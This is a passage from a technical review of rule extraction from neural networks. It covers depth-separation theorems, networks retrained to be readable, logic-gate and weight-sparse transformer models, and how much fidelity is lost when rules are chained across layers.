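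The length also depends on the form of the rules. Eight M-of-N rules can state that at least one input is true, at least two, and so on up to eight. The number of true inputs is odd if, for M equal to 1, 3, 5 or 7, the "at least M" rule holds and the "at least M + 1" rule does not. This takes 72 literals and only one layer of intermediate propositions. A long DNF therefore does not prove that a function needs a deep description, since a DNF can be long just because conjunctions are an inefficient way to express counting.

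Flattening sometimes makes rules shorter. Bader and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs. After substitution, the formula for one output simplifies to the exclusive-or of the inputs, and the other output is always active. Someone who read the rules layer by layer would have to study the hidden neurons to discover this.

### What depth-separation theorems imply

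Depth-separation theorems prove that some functions have a small representation in a deep system but need an enormous one in a shallow system. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that when a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates has a fixed number of layers, the number of gates it needs to compute parity grows faster than any fixed power of the number of inputs. A DNF is a circuit of this kind, and adding one or two layers of rules does not remove the problem.

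Matus Telgarsky proved a related theorem for neural networks in 2016, using functions that fold their input repeatedly. One fold takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns 2x if x is at most ½ and 2 − 2x otherwise. Two rectified linear neurons can compute a fold, so ten folds in a row need only 20 neurons, but the final output is above ½ on 512 separate intervals of x. If a rule can only compare x with fixed numbers, describing those intervals correctly takes 512 rules.

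Keeping the layers does not help here. The final output is above ½ exactly when the value before the last fold is between ¼ and ¾, which requires two splits. The number of splits doubles with each earlier layer, reaching 1,024 at the input. The network is small because its neurons pass on precise numbers, and a single true-or-false proposition preserves very little of such a number. Parity avoids this problem because all its intermediate values are binary. Yet if the rules could refer to the binary digits of x, one short rule would be enough, except at points exactly on a boundary: the output is above ½ if the tenth and eleventh digits after the point differ.

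These theorems have consequences for rule sets because any DNF over binary inputs can be written as a network with one hidden layer and one hidden neuron per conjunction. A function that needs exponentially many neurons in such a network therefore also needs exponentially many conjunctions in a DNF. The reverse does not hold, because the parity of eight inputs needs 128 conjunctions but can be computed with eight hidden neurons.

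The theorems concern functions chosen to make depth necessary. They do not show that training produces such functions, and a network trained on medical records may compute something much simpler. Short rules also approximate some functions better than others. For parity, a conjunction with fewer than eight literals is right for exactly half of the patterns it covers, which is no better than chance. But the merged rules for the breast cancer networks of Shams and colleagues each used only a few of the inputs and still reproduced most of the networks' answers.

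## The case for training networks so that rules can be extracted

The length of the rules depends on both the task and the network that training happens to produce. Backpropagation only lowers the error on the training examples. Many sets of weights reach the same low error, and nothing in the procedure favours those that a person could read. Some researchers therefore change the training or the architecture before extracting rules.

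*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 extraction methods and describes a trade-off between interpretability and predictive performance. Anyone who trains a network to be readable has to make this trade-off before extraction starts, and may also need more computing time or a larger network.

### Retraining for sparse connections and nearly binary neurons

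DeepRED recovered every intermediate step of a parity network that Zilke and colleagues had built by hand with only a few connections per neuron. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) could not repeat this with fully connected networks that had learned parity by backpropagation. They therefore retrain a network before extraction to reduce its connections and make its neurons nearly binary.

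A small example shows why nearly binary neurons help. Suppose a neuron is active when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.2, where h₁ and h₂ are activations between 0 and 1, and an extraction program treats each activation as true if it is above 0.5 and false otherwise. One input gives activations of 0.9 and 0.4, a total of 1.3, so the neuron is active. Another gives 0.6 and 0.4, a total of 1, so it is inactive. Both inputs satisfy "h₁ and not h₂", so any rule about these two propositions gets one of the inputs wrong.

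Now suppose retraining has pushed every activation below 0.05 or above 0.95. If only one of h₁ and h₂ is high, the total is at most 1.05, and if both are high, it is at least 1.9. The rule "active if h₁ and h₂" is then right for every input.

Small rounding errors can still add up. Treating 0.95 as 1 changes the next neuron's total by 0.05 times the connecting weight. With four such inputs, each with weight 1, the total shifts by at most 0.2, but with 100 it can shift by 5. Sparse connections therefore make rounding safer, and they also shorten the rules.

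The neurons in these networks use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. To push activations towards both ends, González and colleagues add a penalty to the training error. For each hidden neuron, it compares the average absolute activation, ρ̂, with a target ρ of 0.99:

ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

The penalty is about 0.64 for an average of 0.5, 0.07 for an average of 0.9, and zero at the target. The program gradually increases the weight of the penalty until accuracy falls, then goes back to the last acceptable network.

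A second program removes connections one at a time, starting where few neighbouring connections are missing, so that the cuts spread through the whole network. It retrains the network after each cut and restores the connection if accuracy does not recover to within 1 percent of the original.

González and colleagues tested both steps on 20 Boolean functions with 6 to 14 inputs. The networks had three hidden layers and answered every input correctly before retraining, so the rules could be compared with a known formula. One formula was "(x₁ and x₃ and x₅) or (x₂ and not x₀ and not x₃ and not x₄ and not x₅)".

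In the rules extracted from the original network, one neuron represents "x₁ and x₃", but x₅ is spread over two others, whose rules contain nine conjunctions and 28 literals. When x₁ and x₃ are true, those rules reduce to x₅. The rules are therefore correct, but few readers would notice what they mean. After both kinds of retraining, a single neuron represents x₅, and others represent "x₁ and x₃", "x₂ and not x₃" and "not x₀ and not x₄".

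Pruning generally made the rules between layers much more compact. It also improved predictions when the extraction program saw only a quarter of the input combinations. For 16 of the 20 functions, rules from pruned networks predicted the remaining answers better than C4.5 trained directly on the same examples. Without retraining, the rules did not differ significantly from C4.5's in accuracy.

But pruning and polarisation work against each other. Pruning forces fewer neurons to carry the same logic, which they do by using intermediate activations. When González and colleagues allowed only one split per neuron, at zero, the rules from networks with pruning alone became much less accurate. The rules from networks with both kinds of retraining lost no significant accuracy, but those networks kept considerably more of their connections.

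On parity, the problem that had prompted the work, the rules were no better than chance on unseen inputs. The method would also be slow on larger networks because it tries every connection separately. A single layer with 784 inputs and 500 neurons would need up to 392,000 rounds of retraining.

### Networks with staircase activations

Bologna and Hayashi (2017), in *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks*, restrict the architecture instead. In a discretized interpretable multi-layer perceptron (DIMLP), each neuron in the first hidden layer receives only one input and applies a 50-step staircase function that approximates the logistic function. With a weight of 10 and a bias of −5, for example, the activation changes only when the input passes 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on.

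Between two such points, the later layers receive the same numbers, however many layers there are. The steps divide the input space into boxes, and the network gives a single answer throughout each box. Conditions such as "input 3 is above 0.42" can match the boxes' boundaries exactly. Because a DIMLP's boundaries already consist of steps, they don't need the stepwise approximation that DeepRED used for slanted boundaries.

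A staircase function is flat almost everywhere, so it gives backpropagation no useful gradient. Bologna and Hayashi calculate the weight changes with the smooth logistic function and use the staircase only to check the error.

To extract rules, the algorithm finds the steps at which the network's answer changes and counts how many training examples each one affects. It builds a decision tree from the most relevant steps, then deletes conditions and widens ranges as long as no training example changes class. The resulting rules agree with the network on all training examples, but a widened rule may cover new inputs that the network would classify differently.

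The deep version starts from stacked autoencoders. Bologna and Hayashi trained one with four hidden layers to tell handwritten fives from eights and compared it with an ensemble of shallow DIMLPs, each trained on a different random sample of the data.

| | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep DIMLP | 99.5% | 96.1% | 96.4% | 879 |
| Ensemble of shallow DIMLPs | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 262 |

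The deep network classified more images correctly than the ensemble, but its rules were less accurate, and there were more than three times as many of them. With only 1,000 training images, the deep network produced 66 rules, and their accuracy fell to 93.7 percent.

The architecture can handle a larger problem. A deep DIMLP with over three million weights recognised all ten digits with 98.6 percent accuracy, slightly better than the 98.4 percent that Bologna and Hayashi cite as the best earlier result for a comparable ordinary network. But extracting rules from it would have taken too long, so they extracted rules for the ten digits only from an ensemble of three small networks, after shrinking the images from 784 inputs to 121.

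### Binarised networks and logic gates

Binarised networks restrict both weights and activations to +1 and −1. An input adds 1 to a neuron's total if it has the same sign as its weight and subtracts 1 otherwise, so the neuron is active when enough inputs match their weights. This is an M-of-N rule, so a binarised network translates into layered rules without loss. But a neuron with 784 connections gives a rule such as 400-of-784, which is hard to interpret. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) list binarisation among the techniques that make a network smaller or faster without making it more interpretable.

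Logic-gate networks have much simpler neurons. Each takes two true-or-false inputs and computes one of the 16 possible functions, such as "and" or "exclusive or". Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues found a way to train them by backpropagation (*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, 2022). Their main aim was speed, and a trained network can classify over a million images of digits per second on a single processor core.

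*Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) explains the two changes that make this training possible. First, inputs can take any value from 0 to 1 during training, and smooth formulas replace the gates, so "a and b" becomes ab and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. Second, each neuron computes a weighted average of all 16 gates, and backpropagation adjusts the weights. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, "and" gives 0.18 and "or" gives 0.92, so a neuron with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on these two gates outputs 0.40. After training, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest weight, here "and". The trained network is then a logical formula and needs no separate extraction step.

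The original version fixes the connections at random. Suh and Jha use a later version, the differentiable logic network, which also learns the connections and where to split continuous inputs. At the end, the network counts the active neurons assigned to each class and chooses the class with the most.

They illustrate its readability with a patient from a hepatitis C data set. The network uses only four of the 12 measurements, and for this patient it produced eight votes for "disease" and seven for "healthy". Tracing the eight votes back to the inputs gives the explanation that one liver enzyme was above 40.62 units per litre and two others were at most 55.09 and 36.22. The explanation leaves out the seven votes for "healthy", which a doctor would surely want to see when the margin is one vote.

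Suh and Jha compared logic networks with ordinary networks on 20 tasks. They also tried distillation, in which the logic network learns to match the ordinary network's class probabilities as well as the true labels. The figures are percentages on test data, with every class weighted equally. The last column shows the best of four distillation methods.

| Task | Ordinary network | Logic network | Best distilled logic network |
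|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Heart disease | 83.8 | 79.7 | 86.6 |
| Hepatitis C | 98.1 | 91.4 | 95.9 |
| Liver disease | 79.3 | 59.4 | 74.9 |
| Stroke | 94.9 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| Letters | 97.0 | 72.6 | 75.5 |

Over all 20 tasks, the ordinary networks average 85.5 percent and the logic networks 76.9 percent. The last column makes distillation look better than it is, because it reports the best result on the test data for each task. Each of the four ways of distilling alone averages between 76.4 and 77.9 percent, so distillation closes little of the gap.

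Adding layers has not closed the gap either. The training signal weakens as it passes back through many averaged gates. In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) reported that extra depth lowered accuracy even with special starting values. They traced the problem to how the networks represent the choice of gate, and proposed a representation that needs a quarter of the parameters.

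An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, found that the random connections are another cause. An early gate in a deep network affects almost every output, so the corrections from different outputs cancel or become too weak to use. Their networks instead connect each gate to one gate in the previous layer and directly to one input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, going from 4 to 150 layers raised the accuracy of these networks from 53.6 to 56.5 percent. With random connections, accuracy fell from 50.6 to 47.9 percent.

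The new design is also easier to read, at least in small pieces. In a trained network with 100 layers, 88 percent of the gates passed on the value from the previous layer unchanged. A typical chain of 100 gates therefore has about 11 that do more than this, and each adds one condition on the brightness of a pixel. A patient reader could follow one chain, but the most accurate network had 128,000 of them, and its answer came from a vote over their outputs.

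That network reached 59.6 percent on CIFAR-10, and one of the same size reached 30.6 percent on a version with 100 classes. An and colleagues treat an image as a flat list of pixels, which puts their networks at a disadvantage. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) adapts the gates to images the way convolutional networks adapt ordinary neurons.

### Networks with named concepts

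Every condition in these image networks concerns the brightness of a pixel, which means little to a reader. Concept-based networks use intermediate propositions that people have named in advance. The first part of such a network might estimate from a photograph whether a bird has a hooked beak, webbed feet or a red breast. The second part predicts the species from these concepts alone.

If training also makes the prediction of each species depend on only a few concepts, a program can list the combinations that occur and write a short formula in DNF, such as "(hooked beak and not webbed feet) or (hooked beak and red breast)". The method needs training images with labels for every concept. Its formulas explain only the step from concepts to species, because the step from pixels to concepts such as "hooked beak" still uses an ordinary deep network.

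### Transformers with few nonzero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied sparse connections to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

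They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each one, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still perform the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

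The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections, and someone could write it as two rules. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, then carries the type of mark to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

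However, a circuit is not always easy to turn into logic. Gao and colleagues replaced each activation in their circuits with one of two values and found that the circuits could still do many of the tasks, but not all. One neuron in the bracket circuit needs three values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. At a fixed model size, having fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but generally made activations harder to convert to binary values. González and colleagues had found the same conflict between sparse connections and binary neurons in much smaller networks.

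In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a true-or-false test for such passages. A test counted as a good description of the weight if restoring the weight only where the test was true recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the test was false recovered at most 25 percent. On new text, the tests reliably met this standard for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6 percent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a short description that meets the standard.

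Another option is to limit the number of active neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small transformer on children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to guess when the neuron would be active. Its guesses were right 87 percent of the time for the sparse transformer and 61 percent for an ordinary transformer that predicted the stories equally well, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The sparse transformer needed eight times as many neurons to predict the stories as well as the ordinary one.

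Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors work best on dense matrices. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reported both problems.

Larger models are possible if a smaller share of their weights is zero. The largest model in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) has about 416 million parameters and predicts steps in mathematical proofs. At most 90 percent of its weights are zero, which leaves at least about 42 million nonzero.

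### Whether a readable network can replace the original

The main objection to all these methods is that they explain a different network from the one people use. If a bank has used a network to refuse a loan, rules from a newly trained network do not explain the refusal. Retraining can preserve nearly all of a network's answers and still change how it reaches them, as with the neurons that came to represent x₅. Distillation does not guarantee the same answers either. On the heart disease task, the best distilled logic network was more accurate than the network it had learned from, so the two must disagree about some patients.

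Supporters reply that if a readable network is equally accurate, people can use it instead of trying to explain a less readable one. Suh and Jha cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that explanations added to a finished model are often unreliable in the high-stakes cases where people most need them, and that models for such cases should be interpretable from the start.

This is a good answer for someone choosing a new model when a readable one performs as well. Logic networks do perform as well on the mushroom and heart disease datasets, but they fall far short on the letter dataset. Weight-sparse transformers can match ordinary models only at small sizes and with much more compute, and Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that they will ever match the most capable models. The answer also doesn't help someone who has to investigate a decision that an existing network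 has already made.

Gao and colleagues have tried to connect the two kinds of network by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activations between the two. In one test, the text contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to "single" and sent the change across the bridge. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a similar test of whether a line of code should end in a colon.

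These tests used a model with only four layers. For the most capable models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, because covering everything the model can do would take too much compute.

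## How much is lost when rules are chained from layer to layer

Someone explaining an existing network cannot retrain it, so the explanation is only as good as the match between the rules and the network. Thrun warned that small errors could build up as the results of one layer's rules are fed into the next. Measured losses range from a few hundredths of a percentage point to more than 15 points, partly because the experiments measured different things.

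### One layer with a new classifier on top

Tran and d'Avila Garcez found the smallest loss when they repeated their 2014 test of single RBMs. They again trained one support vector machine on the RBM's activations and another on the confidence values from the rules. This time they used all 60,000 training images of digits and added a small set of face photographs. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

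| Images | Hidden neurons | RBM activations | Confidence values from rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 500 | 98.553 | 98.530 |
| Digits | 1,000 | 98.680 | 98.562 |
| Letters | 1,000 | 94.928 | 94.729 |
| Faces | 500 | 95.000 | 94.333 |
| Faces | 1,000 | 97.000 | 96.667 |

With 500 neurons, the difference for digits is about two images in 10,000. The differences for faces look larger, but that test set had only 30 images.

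The results show that the confidence values preserve nearly all the information in the activations, but not that the rules can classify images, because the support vector machine does the classifying. It learns from labelled examples what each pattern of values means, so it can correct any regular distortion. If the rules gave 0.1 for every active neuron and 0.9 for every inactive one, the support vector machine would learn the reversed code and lose no accuracy. A second layer of rules could not adapt in this way, because its literals come from weights for which a high value means "active".

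### The whole stack

To measure the loss in a complete classifier, Tran and d'Avila Garcez trained 155 DBNs on 20,000 images of digits. Each network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 500 and 1,000 neurons, and ten outputs. They then classified 10,000 test images using only the extracted rules, from the brightness of the pixels to the final digit. The rules were on average 15.3 percentage points less accurate than the networks, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so the loss varied widely among networks of the same size.

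During training, a program checked each network's error on another 10,000 images. It reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight changes, whenever this error rose, and used the same check to determine when to stop. In a second experiment, Tran and d'Avila Garcez extracted rules after every pass through the training data and checked the rules' error instead of the network's. The average gap fell to 9.3 points, with a standard deviation of 4.2.

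The extraction algorithm had not changed, so the gap narrowed because training now produced networks that suited it better. This is a mild form of training a network for extraction, and it does not help with a network that is already trained. A gap can also narrow because the network gets worse, and the average alone does not show how much of the change came from better rules.

Tran and d'Avila Garcez suggest two causes for the loss. One is that pixel brightness varies more than the true-or-false inputs in the promoter problem, where the rules had stayed close to the networks. The other is that errors may compound from layer to layer. A DBN's neurons can send random zeros and ones to the next layer, but the rules pass on graded values such as 0.6 without sampling, so any error in them enters the next sum.

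The difference between 0.02 points for one layer and 15.3 for the stack may not be due to depth alone, because the two experiments also differ in their final step. With one layer, a support vector machine learned that step from labels, while the stack used extracted rules. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues cite this work for their claim that higher layers lose accuracy, but Liu and Yu's results for autoencoders suggest that the final step matters. With a support vector machine on top at both depths, the rules were no further behind the network's features with two autoencoders than with one.

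A complete set of rules for a shallow network can also be nearly as accurate as the network. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) describes a system that translates neural networks into answer set programs, a kind of logic program. For five versions of a network with one hidden layer, the programs were 1.2 to 2.5 points less accurate than the network. The task and extraction method differed from those used with the DBNs, so the comparison is only rough.

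None of the 155 DBNs had been fine-tuned, so the loss for a finished classifier could be larger.

### Why the gap understates the disagreement

When the rules and the network give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so any accuracy gap comes entirely from inputs on which they disagree. The share of inputs on which they disagree is therefore at least as large as the gap, and larger if the rules correct some of the network's mistakes.

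Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 images correctly and its rules classify 80 correctly. The network and the rules must disagree on at least 15 images. If the rules are right about all five images the network gets wrong, they must be wrong about 20 that it gets right, so the two disagree on 25. For the 155 DBNs, the average accuracy gap of 15.3 points means the average fidelity was at most 84.7 percent.

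The gap in accuracy is even less informative when the network itself makes many mistakes. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) extracted rules from a convolutional network that distinguished desert roads, forest roads and highways. On test images, the network was right 81.5 percent of the time and the rules 81.4 percent, but they could have disagreed on as many as 37 percent of the images. On training images, the network scored 95.0 percent and the rules 85.0 percent, so they disagreed on at least a tenth. The network had apparently learned details of its training images that the rules missed and that were of little use on new ones.

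*J-Miner* (2026) directly reports the fidelity of rules extracted from language models fine-tuned as classifiers. Rules with 16 variables from a single middle layer matched the models' answers in 83.0 to 89.0 percent of test cases, depending on the task. Using nine more layers changed fidelity by less than two points. The rules connect the layer straight to the model's answer, so errors can't build up between layers of rules, but the rules still gave a different answer from the model in at least 11 percent of cases.

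### Splits that do not match

Some of the loss, which Odense calls compression error, comes from the splits that turn activations into true-or-false propositions. Chaining rules adds another problem, because each hidden neuron is both the head of a rule in its own layer and a literal in the rules of the next layer. If the lower rule predicts whether the neuron's activation is above 0.5 but the upper rule tests whether it is above 0.7, the lower rule's result cannot serve as the upper rule's input, because an activation of 0.6 satisfies only the first condition.

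Odense and d'Avila Garcez chose the input splits separately for each neuron they explained. This makes each rule as accurate as possible, but rules from different layers do not fit together. They also fed each layer the network's own values to keep out errors from the layers below. Their measurements therefore describe single layers, and a chain with only one split per neuron could do worse in every layer.

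Odense proposes two ways to make the splits consistent. The first averages the different splits of each neuron, which may lose information. The second chooses one split per neuron in the layer just below the output, then works down, choosing the splits in each layer that best predict the propositions in the layer above. DeepRED avoids the mismatch by predicting every split separately, but it ran out of memory or time in nearly half of its runs.

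### Confidence values and probability

The strict form of the rules, which requires every literal to hold, causes a different kind of loss. Odense proved that a high confidence value is no reason to trust one rule more than another with a low value.

The proof concerns the probability that a rule is true when the RBM generates patterns by itself. This probability is Σₓ P(x)q(x), where P(x) is the probability of the visible pattern x and q(x) is the probability that the rule is true given x. The weights of the hidden neuron determine q(x), but P(x) depends on the whole network.

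Suppose a hidden neuron, h₁, has weights of 4 from both x₁ and x₂ and no bias, so the algorithm extracts 4 : h₁ ↔ x₁ ∧ x₂. If both inputs are true, h₁ is almost certainly active, so the rule almost certainly holds. If exactly one is true, h₁ is still active 98 percent of the time, but the conjunction is false, so the rule holds only 2 percent of the time. A second neuron, h₂, has a weight of 2 from x₁ and a bias of −1, which gives 2 : h₂ ↔ x₁. This rule holds 73 percent of the time whatever the inputs are.

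The rule for h₁ has twice the confidence value of the rule for h₂. It is more probable if x₁ and x₂ are usually true together, but less probable if usually only one of them is true. Extra hidden neurons can give an RBM almost any distribution of visible patterns without changing the weights of h₁ and h₂. So a method that calculates confidence values only from a neuron's own weights can't guarantee that the rule with the higher value is more probable.

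A rule's confidence value can still be a useful hint about whether the rule is correct. In Tran's exclusive-or network, the only wrong rule had by far the lowest confidence value. But Odense's second proposition shows that for any confidence value and any probability above zero, there is an RBM from which the algorithm extracts a rule with higher confidence and lower probability.

The proof uses a hidden neuron with equal weights from all its inputs and no bias. Suppose it has ten inputs, each with a weight of 20, and all 1,024 input patterns are equally likely. The algorithm keeps every literal and extracts 20 : h ↔ x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ … ∧ x₁₀. The patterns fall into three groups:

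- If all ten inputs are true, the neuron is active and the rule holds.
- If all ten are false, the neuron's total is zero, so it is inactive half the time. The rule holds in those cases.
- For the other 1,022 patterns, at least one input is true, so the total is at least 20 and the neuron is almost certainly active. The conjunction is false, so the rule fails.

The rule therefore holds in about 1.5 of 1,024 cases, or 0.15 percent. Larger weights raise the confidence value without making the rule more probable, and adding inputs makes the rule less probable. The neuron computes "at least one input is true", and that rule would hold in 99.95 percent of cases.

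Graded inference avoids the problem in this example because it adds up the ten inputs and multiplies the sum by 20, exactly as the neuron does. A support vector machine trained on the result would lose nothing, even though the rule is almost always false when read as logic.

### Replacing conjunctions with M-of-N rules

Odense's remedy is to keep the literals that the algorithm selects but require only some of them to be true. For each hidden neuron, the revised method works as follows:

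1. Extract the confidence rule, with N literals and confidence value c.
2. Calculate the lowest total the neuron can receive, which is its bias plus all its negative weights.
3. Find the smallest M for which M × c raises this total to zero or more, and write an M-of-N rule.
4. If even N literals are not enough, add the unused input with the largest weight, recalculate c and try again. If no inputs are left, predict that the neuron is never active.

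For a neuron with weights 2, −1 and −0.5 and no bias, the original algorithm gives 1.5 : h ↔ x₁ ∧ ¬x₂. The lowest possible weighted input is −1.5, so one true literal is enough and the new rule is 1-of-{x₁, ¬x₂}. The conjunction is wrong when x₁ and x₂ are both true, whether or not x₃ is, because the neuron is then probably active. The new rule is right for both of those patterns but wrong when only x₃ is true.

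The calculation assumes that every literal contributes the average weight c, so the rule can still be wrong when the literals that are true have small weights. Testing the actual weights would take little extra work, but Odense kept the average for convenience.

Odense tested the method on 12 small RBMs that had each learned "exclusive or", "and", "or" or "not and". Each RBM had three, six or nine visible neurons, and the last one held the result of applying the function to the others. The error is the probability that a rule and its hidden neuron disagree, averaged over all neurons and all visible patterns. The third method in the table searches for M-of-N rules by calculating this error directly at each step.

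| Function, nine visible neurons | Conjunctions | M-of-N rules | M-of-N rules by direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or | 0.277 | 0.123 | 0.104 |
| Not and | 0.272 | 0.130 | 0.123 |
| Or | 0.361 | 0.144 | 0.137 |
| And | 0.282 | 0.124 | 0.105 |

The M-of-N rules had a lower error than the conjunctions in all 12 networks, averaging 0.13 compared with 0.26. For exclusive or with nine visible neurons, the method took 0.04 seconds and the direct search took 89 seconds. The direct search has to go through every visible pattern, so it would be impossible for images.

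Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the neurons are random, and a fixed rule cannot always predict their states. The test also weighted all patterns equally, including the half that break the function the RBM had learned and never occurred in training. The error on realistic inputs could therefore be higher or lower.

Even so, an error of 0.123 means that for each input, on average, about four of the 30 hidden neurons differ from their rules. Odense did not measure what happens when another layer of rules builds on these results. For confidence values, the thesis suggests adding up only the M literals with the highest confidence, but notes that many schemes would probably have to be tried.

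### Whether hidden errors reach the output

Odense did not build chains for deep convolutional networks because some of their layers had inaccurate rules. Odense argues in the thesis that chains are "bottlenecked by their least accurate layer", so a chain could be no better than the rules for that layer. Whether this is true depends on what counts as an error.

Under the thesis's strict definition of fidelity, a set of rules fails on an input if even one rule disagrees with its neuron. A chain therefore cannot do better than its worst layer, and even very accurate rules can fail as a group. Suppose a layer has 500 rules that are each right on 98 percent of inputs, so that on average ten are wrong per input. If their errors are independent, all 500 are right on only about 0.004 percent of inputs (0.98⁵⁰⁰). Real errors are probably not independent. If they all fell on the same 2 percent of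 inputs, the whole layer would be right on the other 98 percent.

But a reader who wants to predict the network's answers needs the output to be right, and the output may not depend on every hidden neuron. With the same 500 rules and independent errors, the result depends on how the output uses them:

- Suppose the output rule is 250-of-500, and about 300 neurons are active for one class and 200 for the other. Ten errors do not change the answer, so the output is almost always right.
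- If the output rule requires three particular neurons to be active, all three are described correctly in 94 percent of cases.
- If the output depends on whether an odd number of neurons is active, every single error reverses it. The output is then right only about half the time.

In the first case, the chain does better at the output than at its hidden layer, so the bottleneck argument does not hold for the output. But a chain can be much worse than any of its rules, as in the last case. The results for DBNs look more like the first case. If one wrong hidden neuron among 1,500 usually changed the answer, the rules would have done little better than guessing, which is right for 10 percent of digits. But nobody has reported how many of the hidden neurons the rules described correctly.

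*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) proves a limit on how much errors can grow in a related situation, where a method replaces one layer's activations with an approximate reconstruction and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If the rest of the network can magnify a difference by at most a factor L, the error in the output is at most L times the error in the reconstruction. Multiplying the layers' separate factors gives a valid L. An error of 0.05 becomes at most 0.8 after four layers that can each double it, and at most about 0.003 after four layers that each halve it.

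Errors may grow far less than this limit allows, since errors in different neurons can cancel out. But the limit does not apply to true-or-false rules. A tiny error can turn "true" into "false" if an activation lies just above a split, so no finite factor can bound how much the error grows. Even a large error changes nothing if the activation is far from the split.

### Rules for several layers of a real network

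Townsend and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of depth. They trained VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, to tell apart three types of road at a time. Each of these layers contains kernels, which are small sets of weights that the network applies across the whole image. The ERIC method adds up the sizes of each kernel's activations over an image and counts the kernel as active if the sum is above that kernel's average for the training images. Because each kernel has only this one threshold, rules from different layers can be chained.

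They first used decision trees to predict the network's answer directly from the last convolutional layer, treating the layers above as a black box. Across ten combinations of road types, the rules were on average 9.5 points less accurate than the network on test images. The gap ranged from 0.1 to 21.3 points, although the network design and the extraction settings were the same each time.

For the combination with the most accurate rules, they then chained rules through the last two convolutional layers, the last three, and so on up to six. As they added layers, accuracy fell and the total length of the rules grew exponentially, though they still considered the accuracy reasonable. To keep the rules manageable, they had to stop splitting the trees much earlier than in the single-layer test.

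This result fits Thrun's warning but does not prove that chaining caused the loss, because lengthening the chain also moves its starting point lower in the network. Townsend and colleagues found that rules from lower layers were generally less accurate even when they led straight to the answer. A six-layer chain might therefore do badly because it begins with a poor true-or-false description of the eighth layer.

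### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would keep the starting layer fixed. Researchers would give every hidden neuron a single split, turn the activations of one layer into true-or-false values, and then compare three ways of getting from those values to an answer:

- Run the rest of the network, replacing each "true" or "false" with the neuron's average activation on that side of its split.
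- Use rules that predict the network's answer directly from the starting layer.
- Use rules that go through every layer in between.

Comparing the original network with the first of these would show how much is lost by using binary values. Comparing the direct rules with the chained ones would show how much is lost by chaining, provided that both sets were about equally long. Researchers should use fidelity for this comparison, since an accuracy gap can hide disagreements, and repeat it from several starting layers. If the chained rules fell further behind the direct ones with every extra layer, Thrun's warning would be right for that network. If they stayed close to the direct ones despite getting many hidden neurons wrong, inaccurate rules for a middle layer would no longer be a reason to avoid chaining.

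For DBNs, researchers should run the test both before and after fine-tuning.

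## Whether hidden layers can be described by rules that are short and accurate

Rules for hidden neurons are useful only if they are accurate and short enough to read. When a program returns a bad rule for a neuron, there may still be a good one that the program missed. Odense and d'Avila Garcez reduced this uncertainty by testing every rule in a large set of candidates for each neuron and measuring how much accuracy the shorter rules lose. Their results are the main evidence that rules describe some layers of a network well but not others.

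### How the search works

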